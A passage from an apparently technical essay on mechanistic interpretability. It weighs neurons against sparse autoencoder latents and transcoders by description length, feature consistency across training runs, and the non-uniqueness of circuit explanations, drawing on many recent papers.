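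On the Dallas question, 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B passed the threshold for importance. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The earlier study had found the same categories. Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron usually switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

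Researchers can use neurons to find intermediate steps that they had previously found with dictionaries. But the readable account covers 23 of the 257 neurons, and people chose those 23 partly because their labels made sense. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### From nodes to bits

A node count gives a neuron and a latent equal weight, although a latent takes more bits to name. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in all, so naming one neuron takes log₂ 458,752, or 18.8 bits. The SAEs have 32,768 latents per layer, or 1,048,576 in all, so naming one latent takes 20 bits.

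Even that small difference nearly disappears if we count the sign, since a neuron in a gated layer often has a different meaning when it is negative. Adding a bit for the sign, which latents don't need, brings a neuron to 19.8 bits. (Both kinds of node also need a few bits for the token position, because the same unit at another token is a separate node.)

| | Neurons | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
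| Bits to name one node | 19.8 | 20 |
| Bits to name 200 nodes | 3,961 | 4,000 |
| Bits for those nodes' directions | 0 | 6.6 million |

The last row is decisive because anyone who has the network already has each neuron's direction, but needs another 4,096 numbers for each latent's direction. At 8 bits per number, 200 directions take about 6.6 million bits. Working out when each latent is active also requires its encoder weights, which doubles the total.

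Reusing the same dictionary for many circuits does little to offset its length. The decoders for all 32 layers contain about 4.3 billion numbers, or 34 billion bits. Even if latents halved the number of nodes in every circuit, each circuit would save only about 2,000 bits, so it would take over 17 million circuits to offset the decoders' length. A dictionary can still shorten a description of activations, as it did on GPT-2, where the savings offset the dictionary's length within at most a few hundred thousand tokens.

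The error nodes would add more. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) report in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE from the same Llama collection explained only 59% of the variance in a middle layer. The error node contains the rest. Naming that node takes few bits, but stating its value takes 4,096 numbers, or about 33,000 bits, compared with 8 bits for the value of a latent.

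A reader who already has the SAEs can see which latents are active and choose only among those, so each latent takes fewer bits to name. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that between 10,700 and 31,100 latents per example received nonzero importance scores in Gemma-2-2B. Naming one of these takes 13 to 15 bits, while naming one of the model's 239,616 neurons takes about 18.

A list of nodes also leaves out how they are connected. When Arora and colleagues tested connections between the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. Specifying which 100,000 out of 500,000 possible connections takes roughly 360,000 bits, about ninety times as many as naming 200 neurons. The researchers didn't measure the connections between latents, so we can't tell from this experiment which unit gives the shorter complete circuit.

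Researchers can shorten the list of connections by training the network to have fewer. In the models described in OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, most of the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers then removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its ability to do the task. *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* presents this as a route to a fully interpretable model of moderate size. Such models show that training can make neurons good units of description. But these models are very inefficient to train, and work on using them to explain ordinary models is still preliminary.

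### What dictionaries add to neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) give the most detailed reply to Arora and colleagues. They treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate units, kept only the most active units at each token, and compared them with transcoders.

With the other neurons discarded, the remaining neurons in Gemma 3 4B reconstructed the MLP's output worse than a constant would. But after Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear correction for each layer's output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than they did with transcoders, even though the transcoders still reconstructed the output better. This suggests that some of what transcoders reconstruct makes little difference to the model's predictions. The correction adds to the description, but at 2,560 × 2,560 numbers per layer it is about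 200 times smaller than a transcoder with 262,144 latents.

They also found that many transcoder latents are close copies of neurons. They call a latent a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both nearly match those of one neuron. In the later layers of most of the 13 transcoders they examined, neuron features accounted for around half or more of all activity, but early layers had few of them.

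Neuron features also accounted for nearly all of the resemblance between a transcoder and the MLP it replaces. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the two outputs change when the input changes slightly, with 1 being a perfect match. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder and the neuron features alone both scored about 0.3, while the other latents scored about 0.05.

In arithmetic, too, neurons and learned features largely coincide. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder latents that match these neurons, and removing those latents' contributions reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

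Transcoders did better than neurons on narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the unit that best detected each phrase and looked at the text that activated it most strongly. The chosen transcoder latent was active on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the chosen neuron almost never was. When between 10 and 100 units were active, Gemma's public transcoders also scored higher than neurons on a measure of how much of a prediction a circuit accounts for.

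Ye and colleagues found smaller differences on a standard benchmark for SAEs. One of its tests predicts properties of a text, such as sentiment, from a few units' activations:

| Units | Gemma-2-2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| All neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.768 | 0.832 |
| Neurons of an untrained model | 0.798 | 0.837 |

Neurons and latents score about the same, but untrained models score nearly as well, so the test provides little evidence about what either kind of unit gained from training. Neurons do worse relative to latents when only ten may be active. In a separate manual check, people found recognisable concepts almost as easily among neurons as among latents.

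### Describing a unit in words

The bits that identify a unit don't describe what it does. A polysemantic neuron might need a long description in words, which could cancel any advantage of having fewer parts.

Short labels usually describe only a neuron's strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder latents when the examples came from the strongest activations, but clearly less interpretable when they came from the full range. This would help explain the 2023 ratings.

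Weaker activations seem to matter more in some networks than in others. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, removed the neurons of an image-recognition network one at a time. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its effect on the network's performance, and the top half of images accounted for 77%. They therefore describe each neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, such as "dog" and "pet". These descriptions predicted activations on new images much better than existing short labels did.

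In Gemma 3 4B, by contrast, a few dozen strongly active neurons per layer were enough to keep the predictions close to the original model's. Each layer has 20,480 signed neurons, so keeping 64 per token means each neuron is kept on about 0.3% of tokens on average. If the Gemma result holds for other language models, a label for the strongest activations may cover more of a neuron's role in language models than in image networks. However, the trained correction may compensate for some of what the weaker activations did.

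If a neuron's meanings are clearly separate, having several of them can add little to the description length. A neuron with eight meanings needs eight labels, but once a reader has the list, specifying which one applies to a given input takes only 3 bits. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's activations often fall into coherent clusters.

Some concepts are represented by several neurons together. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer are active, and none is specific to red. A transcoder has latents that combine two to four neurons and mean "red". Naming three signed neurons in that layer takes 43 bits, while naming one latent takes 18. The neuron account must also explain why the combination means red when each neuron alone does not.

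Latents have short labels partly because the labels leave out what distinguishes one latent from another. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 82% of them shared a label with at least one other latent. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 latents across 18 layers.

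Identifying one of 722 latents takes 9.5 bits, and a label supplies 6.65 of them on average. Several latents can share a label, so a reader still needs 2.85 bits to choose among about seven latents. That is close to the 3 bits needed to choose among a neuron's eight meanings.

This sample probably exaggerates the problem, because many of the latents came from work on subject–verb agreement, where many plural nouns are to be expected. Latents in different layers can also legitimately share a label if the network passes the same information along. But some of the annotators' notes record real differences that the labels omit, such as a latent being active mainly in algebra or in scientific contexts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) also reports difficulty telling thematically similar latents apart in Llama 3.1.

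Automatic labels for neurons can be just as vague. In Arora and colleagues' prepositional-phrase task, the label for the negative side of the most important neuron at the subject noun included "direct references to objects or concepts". When the researchers read the texts that activated it, they found plural English subjects, such as "they", a description that is far more informative about verb agreement.

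The usual automated scores can't detect this kind of vagueness, because they check only whether a label predicts when its own unit is active. McCann proposes taking two units that are often active on the same texts and finding texts that activate only one of them. A judge then uses the first unit's label to pick out the texts that activate it. A label that fits both units equally well would score about 50%, the same as guessing. McCann has not yet run the test, but applying it to neurons and latents from the same layer, over their full range of activations, would give a fairer comparison of clarity than the ratings from 2023.

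## Does minimising description length yield one set of features?

Each comparison between neurons and learned features used one dictionary for a given layer. Training a larger SAE on the same activations, or retraining the same SAE from a different random start, would have produced different latents to compare. The neurons, however, are fixed by the network. If researchers are to choose units by description length, minimising it should lead them to one of the many dictionaries they can train, or at least to a group of dictionaries that hardly differ.

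Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves out nothing the network represents) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find such a set. Leask and colleagues tested this on eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2, trained in the same way but with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

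Their first method, stitching, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information the smaller SAE was missing and counts as novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, so the reconstruction now includes it twice. In that case the researchers swap the old latents for their counterparts from the larger SAE. They couldn't test every combination, so they classed a latent as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE.

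By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were novel compared with the smallest. One is active on the phrase "make sure", and the latents nearest to it in the smallest SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. Novel latents also appeared at each of the next three doublings in size. The small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and the largest may be too, since the error is still falling at 98,304 latents.

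Counting bits doesn't settle which of the eight SAEs to use. The table uses the upper bound from the earlier GPT-2 estimate, which allows 7 bits for each active latent's value plus the bits to identify it. The last column also accounts for error. Halving the squared error saves half a bit for each of the 768 coordinates, so the column subtracts the bits each SAE saves this way relative to the smallest SAE.

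| Latents | L0 | Squared error | Bits for the latents | Bits after allowing for the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 584 | 584 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 695 | 582 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 788 | 586 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 858 | 574 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 904 | 559 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 926 | 530 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 958 | 509 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 1,035 | 554 |

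Ayonrinde and colleagues ignore any error below a tolerance ε, so they choose the SAE with the shortest description among those that meet the tolerance. That SAE has 3,072 latents when ε = 2 and 24,576 when ε = 1.4. If the sender must also transmit the error, the SAE with 49,152 latents has the shortest total description. The last column assumes that errors have a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every coordinate. Leask and colleagues used the same sparsity penalty throughout, so a larger SAE with a stronger penalty might have a shorter description than a smaller one with the same error. A fuller search could change which SAEs are chosen, but it would still need a rule for how to treat the error.

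### Taking "Einstein" apart

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE on the dictionary of the first. This meta-SAE approximates each of the 49,152 directions in one GPT-2 dictionary using about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents". It split the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. It split the one for rugby into sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words beginning with R.

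These parts carry information about the latents. Given only the labels of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size, so the large dictionary seems to consist partly of combinations of latents that a small one finds separately.

However, the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the directions it decomposes. The "Einstein" latent might combine "scientist" and "German" with a component specific to Einstein. A network that places related things near each other would also produce shared components, even if it never used them separately. The result is good evidence that the latents in a large dictionary are related in a way that a flat list doesn't show, but weaker evidence that the smaller parts are the real units.

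There may be no general answer to how finely to divide units. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define an atomic unit as one that a chosen form of explanation doesn't break down further, and judge whether a latent has a single meaning against a list of concepts at a stated level of detail. A dictionary with fewer latents than the list requires must omit or merge concepts, and one with too many will contain duplicates or latents that are never active. By this definition, the right dictionary size depends on the list. Leask and colleagues reach a similar position from their experiments. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task. Their experiments covered only two models and no very large SAEs.

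### Blue squares under several codes

Leask and colleagues attribute compound latents to the sparsity penalty. Their example, discussed earlier in connection with the strong feature hypothesis, has three colours and three shapes in nine equally common combinations. The L0 penalty is lower with one latent for each combination than with six single-attribute latents, because a blue square then activates one latent instead of two.

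Whether counting bits does any better depends on the code.

| How the sender encodes the active latents | Six single attributes | Nine combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Each latent separately, as on or off | 5.51 | 4.53 |
| By naming each active latent in turn | 5.17 | 3.17 |
| By naming the set of active latents | 3.91 | 3.17 |
| With a code that knows which latents exclude each other | 3.17 | 3.17 |

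The first row uses the code that Ayonrinde and colleagues require. Each single-attribute latent is active on a third of inputs and has an entropy of 0.918 bits, while each combination is active on a ninth and has an entropy of 0.503 bits. In the last row, the sender chooses either one of three colours and one of three shapes, which takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 bits, or one of nine combinations, which takes log₂ 9 bits. The two totals are equal because both dictionaries carry the same information.

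When the two dictionaries encode the inputs in the same number of bits, the total description lengths differ only by the length of the dictionary. In a layer as wide as GPT-2's, three extra directions take 18,432 bits at 8 bits per number, so the six single attributes give a description shorter by that amount for any number of inputs. Under the first code, the nine combinations save 0.98 bits per input, which offsets their longer dictionary after about 19,000 inputs. The activations and the two dictionaries are the same in both cases, so the choice of unit here depends on the code.

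The tie in the last row also depends on the data, because it holds only when colour and shape are independent. If every colour always came with its own shape, three combined latents would need 1.58 bits per input, while separate choices of colour and shape would still need 3.17, so combining them would record a real regularity. Independent attributes have no such regularity, and the combined latents win under the first three codes only because those codes waste bits on patterns that never occur, such as two colours at once. The last code gives the shortest message, but to write it the sender must already know that the latents form two groups with three alternatives each, which amounts to treating "colour" and "shape" as the units.

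Researchers can also write a criterion that directly reverses the preference. *C²R* (2026) argues that penalties computed on one input at a time, such as L1, cannot distinguish atomic features from split ones. It instead proposes a penalty computed over a batch of inputs. For each latent, the penalty takes the square root of the sum of its squared activations, and then it adds the results across latents. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and have length 1, a combination of one colour and one shape has length √2, so a latent with a direction of length 1 needs an activation of √2 to represent it.

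| Penalty, for 900 inputs | Six single attributes | Nine combinations |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1,800 | 1,273 |
| Batch penalty from *C²R* | 104 | 127 |

L1 favours the combinations, whereas the batch penalty favours the single attributes. The batch penalty is therefore useful to anyone who already thinks colours and shapes are the right units, but it isn't independent evidence that they are.

### When a sparse description is unique

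Long before SAEs, mathematicians worked out conditions under which data have only one sparse description. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, state the main one in terms of the spark of a dictionary, which is the size of the smallest set of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2k, no vector has two different descriptions that each use at most k latents. The reason is short. If z and z′ both described the same vector, then

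$$Dz = Dz' \quad\Rightarrow\quad D(z - z') = 0$$

and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, so at most 2k directions would be linearly dependent. The Gemma Scope example of two equally sparse codes for one vector involved three dependent directions. Its spark was therefore at most 3, too small to guarantee uniqueness with two active latents.

That result assumes the dictionary is known. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed et al., 2026) uses a stronger theorem by Hillar and Sommer that also covers learning the dictionary. If two dictionaries of the same size both satisfy the spark condition and both exactly reproduce a sufficiently varied set of k-sparse data, they are the same except for the order and scale of their entries.

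The theorem applies only once the dictionary size and the number of active latents are fixed. In the example with colours and shapes, the nine combinations have a spark of 4, because red square + blue circle = red circle + blue square, and this is enough to make descriptions with one active latent unique. If the directions of the six single attributes are linearly independent, they give unique descriptions with two active latents. Each dictionary can pass the test at its own sparsity, so the test doesn't determine which one to use.

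The requirement of varied data also does a lot of work. Suppose every input has exactly one colour and one shape, always at full strength. Then we can add any vector c to all three colour directions and subtract it from all three shape directions:

$$(\text{colour} + c) + (\text{shape} - c) = \text{colour} + \text{shape}$$

Even with six latents and two active, infinitely many dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly. Inputs in which the strengths of colour and shape vary independently would remove this freedom.

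It is very hard to check whether a trained SAE meets these conditions. Computing the spark is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for large dictionaries. A quicker test uses coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity μ between any two directions in the dictionary. Uniqueness follows if

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

For an SAE with 40 active latents, μ would have to be below 0.013. But if 4,096 directions share a space of 768 dimensions, at least one pair must have a similarity of 0.033 or more, so no SAE of that shape can meet this condition. The data requirement is no easier to meet. For a toy dictionary of 16 entries with three active, the varied set in Hillar and Sommer's theorem has 940,800 vectors. For 4,096 entries with 40 active, the number of vectors has about 195 digits. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so failing them doesn't prove that a second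 description exists. Song and colleagues accept that nobody can verify the data requirement from a finite sample, and they treat agreement between trained SAEs as empirical evidence instead.

### Training the same SAE twice

Song and colleagues trained seven types of SAE on a layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using 16,384 latents and 500 million tokens. Runs of the same type differed only in their random seed. To compare two runs, they paired the latents one to one so that the directions matched as closely as possible, then averaged the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. Identical sets of directions score 1, and two random sets of this size would score roughly 0.15.

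The best types reached about 0.80. One of them was TopK, which keeps only the k largest activations on each input. This is much better than earlier work had suggested, since Song and colleagues cite a result by Paulo and Belrose in which as few as 30% of latents matched. But they also chose the settings for each type that gave the highest agreement, so an SAE that someone tuned for low error would probably score lower. Agreement was much better for common latents than for rare ones:

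| Times active per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

About 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58. A language model rated the similarity of automatically written labels for a sample of those pairs at 8.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 1.7 for the worst-matched pairs.

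Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report how well SAEs from different training runs agree, alongside reconstruction error and sparsity. People share SAEs between projects, label the latents and use them to change a model's behaviour, all on the assumption that a latent isn't an accident of one training run. Reconstruction error doesn't reveal poor agreement, because SAEs with similar errors can differ a lot in how well they agree across runs.

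That is a good reason to measure agreement, but agreement doesn't establish whether the latents are correct. In a toy experiment by Wang and colleagues with 100 known features, ordinary SAEs agreed better with each other (0.57) than with the true features (0.48). Runs can also disagree when each one matches the true features well. When Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 latents for 80 known features, each run matched the true features at 0.95, but the runs matched each other at only 0.77 because they had learned different near-duplicates. The runs in each comparison also share one dictionary size and one sparsity level, so even perfect agreement between seeds wouldn't resolve the choice raised by stitching and meta-SAEs.

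Two SAEs can also have the same dictionary and still describe a vector differently. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, whatever error one encoder achieves, another achieves the same error while activating different latents on some inputs. They therefore measured agreement on the active latents as well as on the directions. For the latents, they divided the number active in both runs by the number active in either.

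They then tried three successive changes to make SAEs more consistent. First, they allowed negative activations, so the dictionary doesn't need separate entries for opposite directions. Second, they penalised dictionaries in which latents that could plausibly be active together are too far from perpendicular. This penalty is a practical substitute for the uniqueness conditions, because it covers only combinations that the data make likely. Third, they gave the encoder five steps instead of one. The table shows the results for synthetic data with 4,096 known features and for Pythia-160M.

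| Version | Synthetic, directions | Synthetic, active latents | Pythia, directions | Pythia, active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative activations | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With five encoder steps as well | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Both runs use 40 latents per token, so an overlap of 0.40 means that they share about 23 of them. On the synthetic data, the full method recovered practically the same dictionary and the same active latents every time. On Pythia, it had the lowest error of the four but the worst agreement. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the remaining obstacle is optimisation, but the results fit another explanation equally well. The synthetic data were sparse sums of 4,096 fixed directions. If Pythia's activations are not, many dictionaries may describe them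 about equally well, and a better encoder may simply reach more of those dictionaries.

### SAEs against random directions

If many dictionaries describe the activations about equally well, even partly random ones might do so too. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In one baseline, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values and trained the rest of the SAE. In a second, they fixed the encoder's weights instead. In a third, they trained the directions but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

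The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting a given concept with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 at changing one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without disturbing others. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on these tests don't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

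The close results come largely from the third baseline, whose directions can still learn a good deal from training. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction starts out almost perpendicular to any particular feature. If it must keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, it can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with that feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The strictly fixed baselines did clearly worse on several tests. With random directions, one type of SAE explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and the score for changing facts was at most 0.62. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Training therefore finds something that random directions lack. But fixed random directions matched trained ones at detecting concepts at one sparsity level (0.70 for both), probably because some of the 73,728 latents will line up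 with almost any concept by chance.

### The criterion or the training

Someone who favours description length can reply that none of this counts against the principle. Training an SAE minimises a proxy for description length, and may not minimise even the proxy well. Perhaps one dictionary has the lowest total description length and the trained SAEs have all failed to find it, in different ways.

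Evidence suggests that training often fails to find a correct dictionary even when one exists. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) proves that, for some data, the SAE loss has exponentially many local minima in which training could get stuck. Korznikov and colleagues gave four types of SAE exactly the right dictionary size and sparsity for synthetic data built from 3,200 equally common features. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while a close relative, which fixes the number of active latents only on average over a batch, recovered only three features. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other types 7 to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance.

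Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, ran a larger test with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. In many settings, some features were active only when a "parent" feature was. Theory predicts that with one such pair, the best dictionary has one entry for the parent and a merged entry for the two together. In 200 careful training runs and 3,300 quicker ones, no SAE recovered all the features and none merged a pair. Instead, the SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly with far too many latents active on each input. In the best-aligned setting with 256 latents, about 115 were active on each input, compared with about six true features. Doubling the training time hardly changed the result.

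Counting bits directly would have ruled out those dictionaries. At 7 bits per value, 115 activations take about 800 bits and six take about 42, excluding the bits needed to identify the active latents. Rounding would turn some of the smallest activations into zeros, which would narrow the gap but probably not close it. In this case, at least, the problem comes from the training or from using L1 as a substitute for bits. Plascencia does not blame the optimiser alone, since the simple encoder, the number of features and the limited data could each contribute.

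Other results show that the training objective can reward the wrong dictionary. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* considers a feature whose vectors point equally in all directions in a plane. Two perpendicular dictionary entries, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are enough to describe it. Suppose the dictionary also contains a spare copy of (1, 0), and the loss is half the squared error plus the sum of the activations. The best description of the vector (3, 3) then has activations of 2 and 2, for a loss of 1 + 4 = 5. If the spare entry is rotated to the diagonal, a single activation of 3.24 lowers the loss to 0.5 + 3.24 = 3.74.

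The spare entry can stay inactive wherever it doesn't help, so rotating it never raises the loss on any vector. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that even the smallest rotation lowers the average loss. A continuous path therefore leads from the unsplit dictionary to a split one without the loss ever rising above its starting value, so a better optimiser wouldn't prevent this kind of splitting. The proof covers L1 with ideal activations and a single feature, and doesn't extend to TopK. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) reaches a related conclusion by deriving conditions that every local optimum must satisfy. It attributes splitting to a pressure on latents to be inactive at different times, and finds that sparse, independent features are stable.

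Researchers could separate the two explanations by freezing dictionaries trained from different seeds and using the same thorough search to find the shortest description of new activations with each. They would then compare the total lengths, including the dictionaries and the errors. If one total were clearly lower, the other run would have failed to find the better dictionary. If dictionaries with substantially different latents had nearly equal totals, and longer searches found nothing shorter, the criterion would not distinguish between them. On synthetic data, researchers could also start training from the true dictionary. If an SAE's loss fell as it moved away from that dictionary, the true dictionary would not minimise the training objective.

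Nelson and colleagues did part of the first test when they replaced the trained encoders with a standard search algorithm. For TopK on Pythia, the overlap between runs was 0.35 with the search and 0.40 with the trained encoders, so a poor encoder is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, the algorithm can miss the best combination of latents because it chooses them one at a time, and Nelson and colleagues didn't compare total bits.

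Neither test would resolve the disagreement between the codes in the example with colours and shapes. The totals in that example are calculated exactly, with both dictionaries given, so the disagreement would remain even if training were perfect.

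## Can interventions or practical tasks choose the units?

When two codes rank a pair of dictionaries differently, recording more activations may not show which dictionary is better. But researchers can also change a network's activations and observe how its output changes. If an account predicts those changes correctly, that is evidence for it that doesn't depend on the choice of code.

An intervention has to change something in particular, however, so it already assumes a unit. In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on one input but replaces one unit's value with its value on another input. Suppose the first input gives the two-neuron layer the activations (3, 3), the second gives (4, −4), and the next neuron adds the two activations. If we swap the first neuron's value, the layer becomes (4, 3) and the sum goes from 6 to 7. If we swap the amount of the first diagonal,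 it goes from 3 to 0, the layer becomes (0, 0) and the sum is 0. Both results are facts about the network, but they can support one unit over the other only if an account written in that unit predicts such results better.

### Many explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested how far this narrows the choice, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers searched for explanations in two ways.

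- Circuits first: they removed everything outside a candidate circuit and kept the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled each neuron with a logic gate that fitted its activations. There were 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations.
- Algorithms first: they wrote XOR as a formula made of simpler gates, assigned the gates to neurons, and checked the assignment with interchange interventions. With only two formulas, they found 159 assignments that predicted every result.

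Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid assignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because some of the explanations differ only in notation. Méloux and colleagues list the full results for another XOR network, where 4 of 56 formulas passed the intervention test. Two of the four use the same pair of neurons. In one formula, they represent "A or B" and "not both". In the other, they represent "neither" and "both", which is the same computation with true and false swapped.

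Other explanations multiply because every label must be either true or false. In one circuit of that network, a neuron's activation falls as more of the inputs are true, so it has three levels. Its label depends on where we divide them:

| True inputs | Activation | Cutoff at 0.321 ("neither") | Cutoff at −0.003 ("not both") |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | above 0.321 | true | true |
| One | in between | false | true |
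| Both | below −0.003 | false | false |

A three-valued unit representing the number of true inputs would cover both readings. The same difficulty arose with colour and shape in dictionaries of on-or-off latents.

Some of the differences are real, though. In the same network, "A or B" could be assigned to either of two neurons. Multiple circuits also occur in tasks other than XOR. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

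They doubt that simplicity can resolve this, and ask whether we should reject a quite different explanation just because it has one more node. In their view, whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to predict or control a network can accept several explanations, much as physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics. Finding out which algorithm the network runs requires stricter tests. For example, an explanation might have to account for all of the network's states and justify leaving any component out.

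### A finished detector or its two inputs

In trained networks, nobody knows the right answer in advance. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) used transformers that the compiler Tracr had built from short programs, so their algorithms are known. Tracr also labels the residual-stream coordinates that hold each program variable.

Two of the programs detect an A followed immediately by a B. Erramilli ran them on all 243 possible input sequences, which gave 1,215 positions to predict, and described the activations in two bases. The full basis includes a coordinate for the detector's output. The restricted basis includes only information available before that output is computed, such as whether the previous token is A and whether the current one is B.

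In the full basis, a weighted sum of coordinates predicts the detector with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 1.0, but in the restricted basis it explains only about half the variance. Adding products of pairs of coordinates brings R² back to 1.0. As expected, the product that matters is "previous token is A" times "current token is B".

A short calculation gives the same figure of one half. If A, B and C are equally common and independent, the best weighted sum makes these predictions:

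| Previous token is A, current token is B | Detector | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 1 | 0.56 |
| Only one true | 0 | 0.22 |
| Neither true | 0 | −0.11 |

The detector's variance is 8/81, and the variance of these predictions is 4/81. The same computation is therefore a simple sum in one basis and an interaction in the other.

Erramilli also checked that the model uses the detector. Removing the detector's coordinates just before the output reduced the R² for the model's output from 1.00 to about −0.05 in one program and −0.51 in the other. A negative R² is worse than always guessing the average. Putting back a version reconstructed from weighted sums raised R² to about 0.55, and a version that included the products restored it to 1.00.

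Erramilli concludes that a basis is an experimental hypothesis, and that responses to interventions can't supply it by themselves. But the two bases in this experiment are compatible, because they describe successive stages of one computation. A researcher could include both in one account and specify where the detector is formed. Interventions at different layers could test that claim about location, although Erramilli intervened only at the last stage.

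One could instead choose units whose effects add up. In this example, that would favour the finished detector. It would also favour very large units, as another of Erramilli's experiments illustrates. GPT-2 small can complete sentences such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to" with the right name. Removing three attention heads that promote the right name reduced that name's lead over the wrong one by 0.463, and removing eight backup heads reduced it by 0.350. If these effects added up, removing both groups would have reduced the lead by 0.813, but it fell by 1.869. Treating the eleven heads as one unit would remove this interaction from the account, and treating the whole network as one unit would remove every interaction.

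### A map that fits any algorithm

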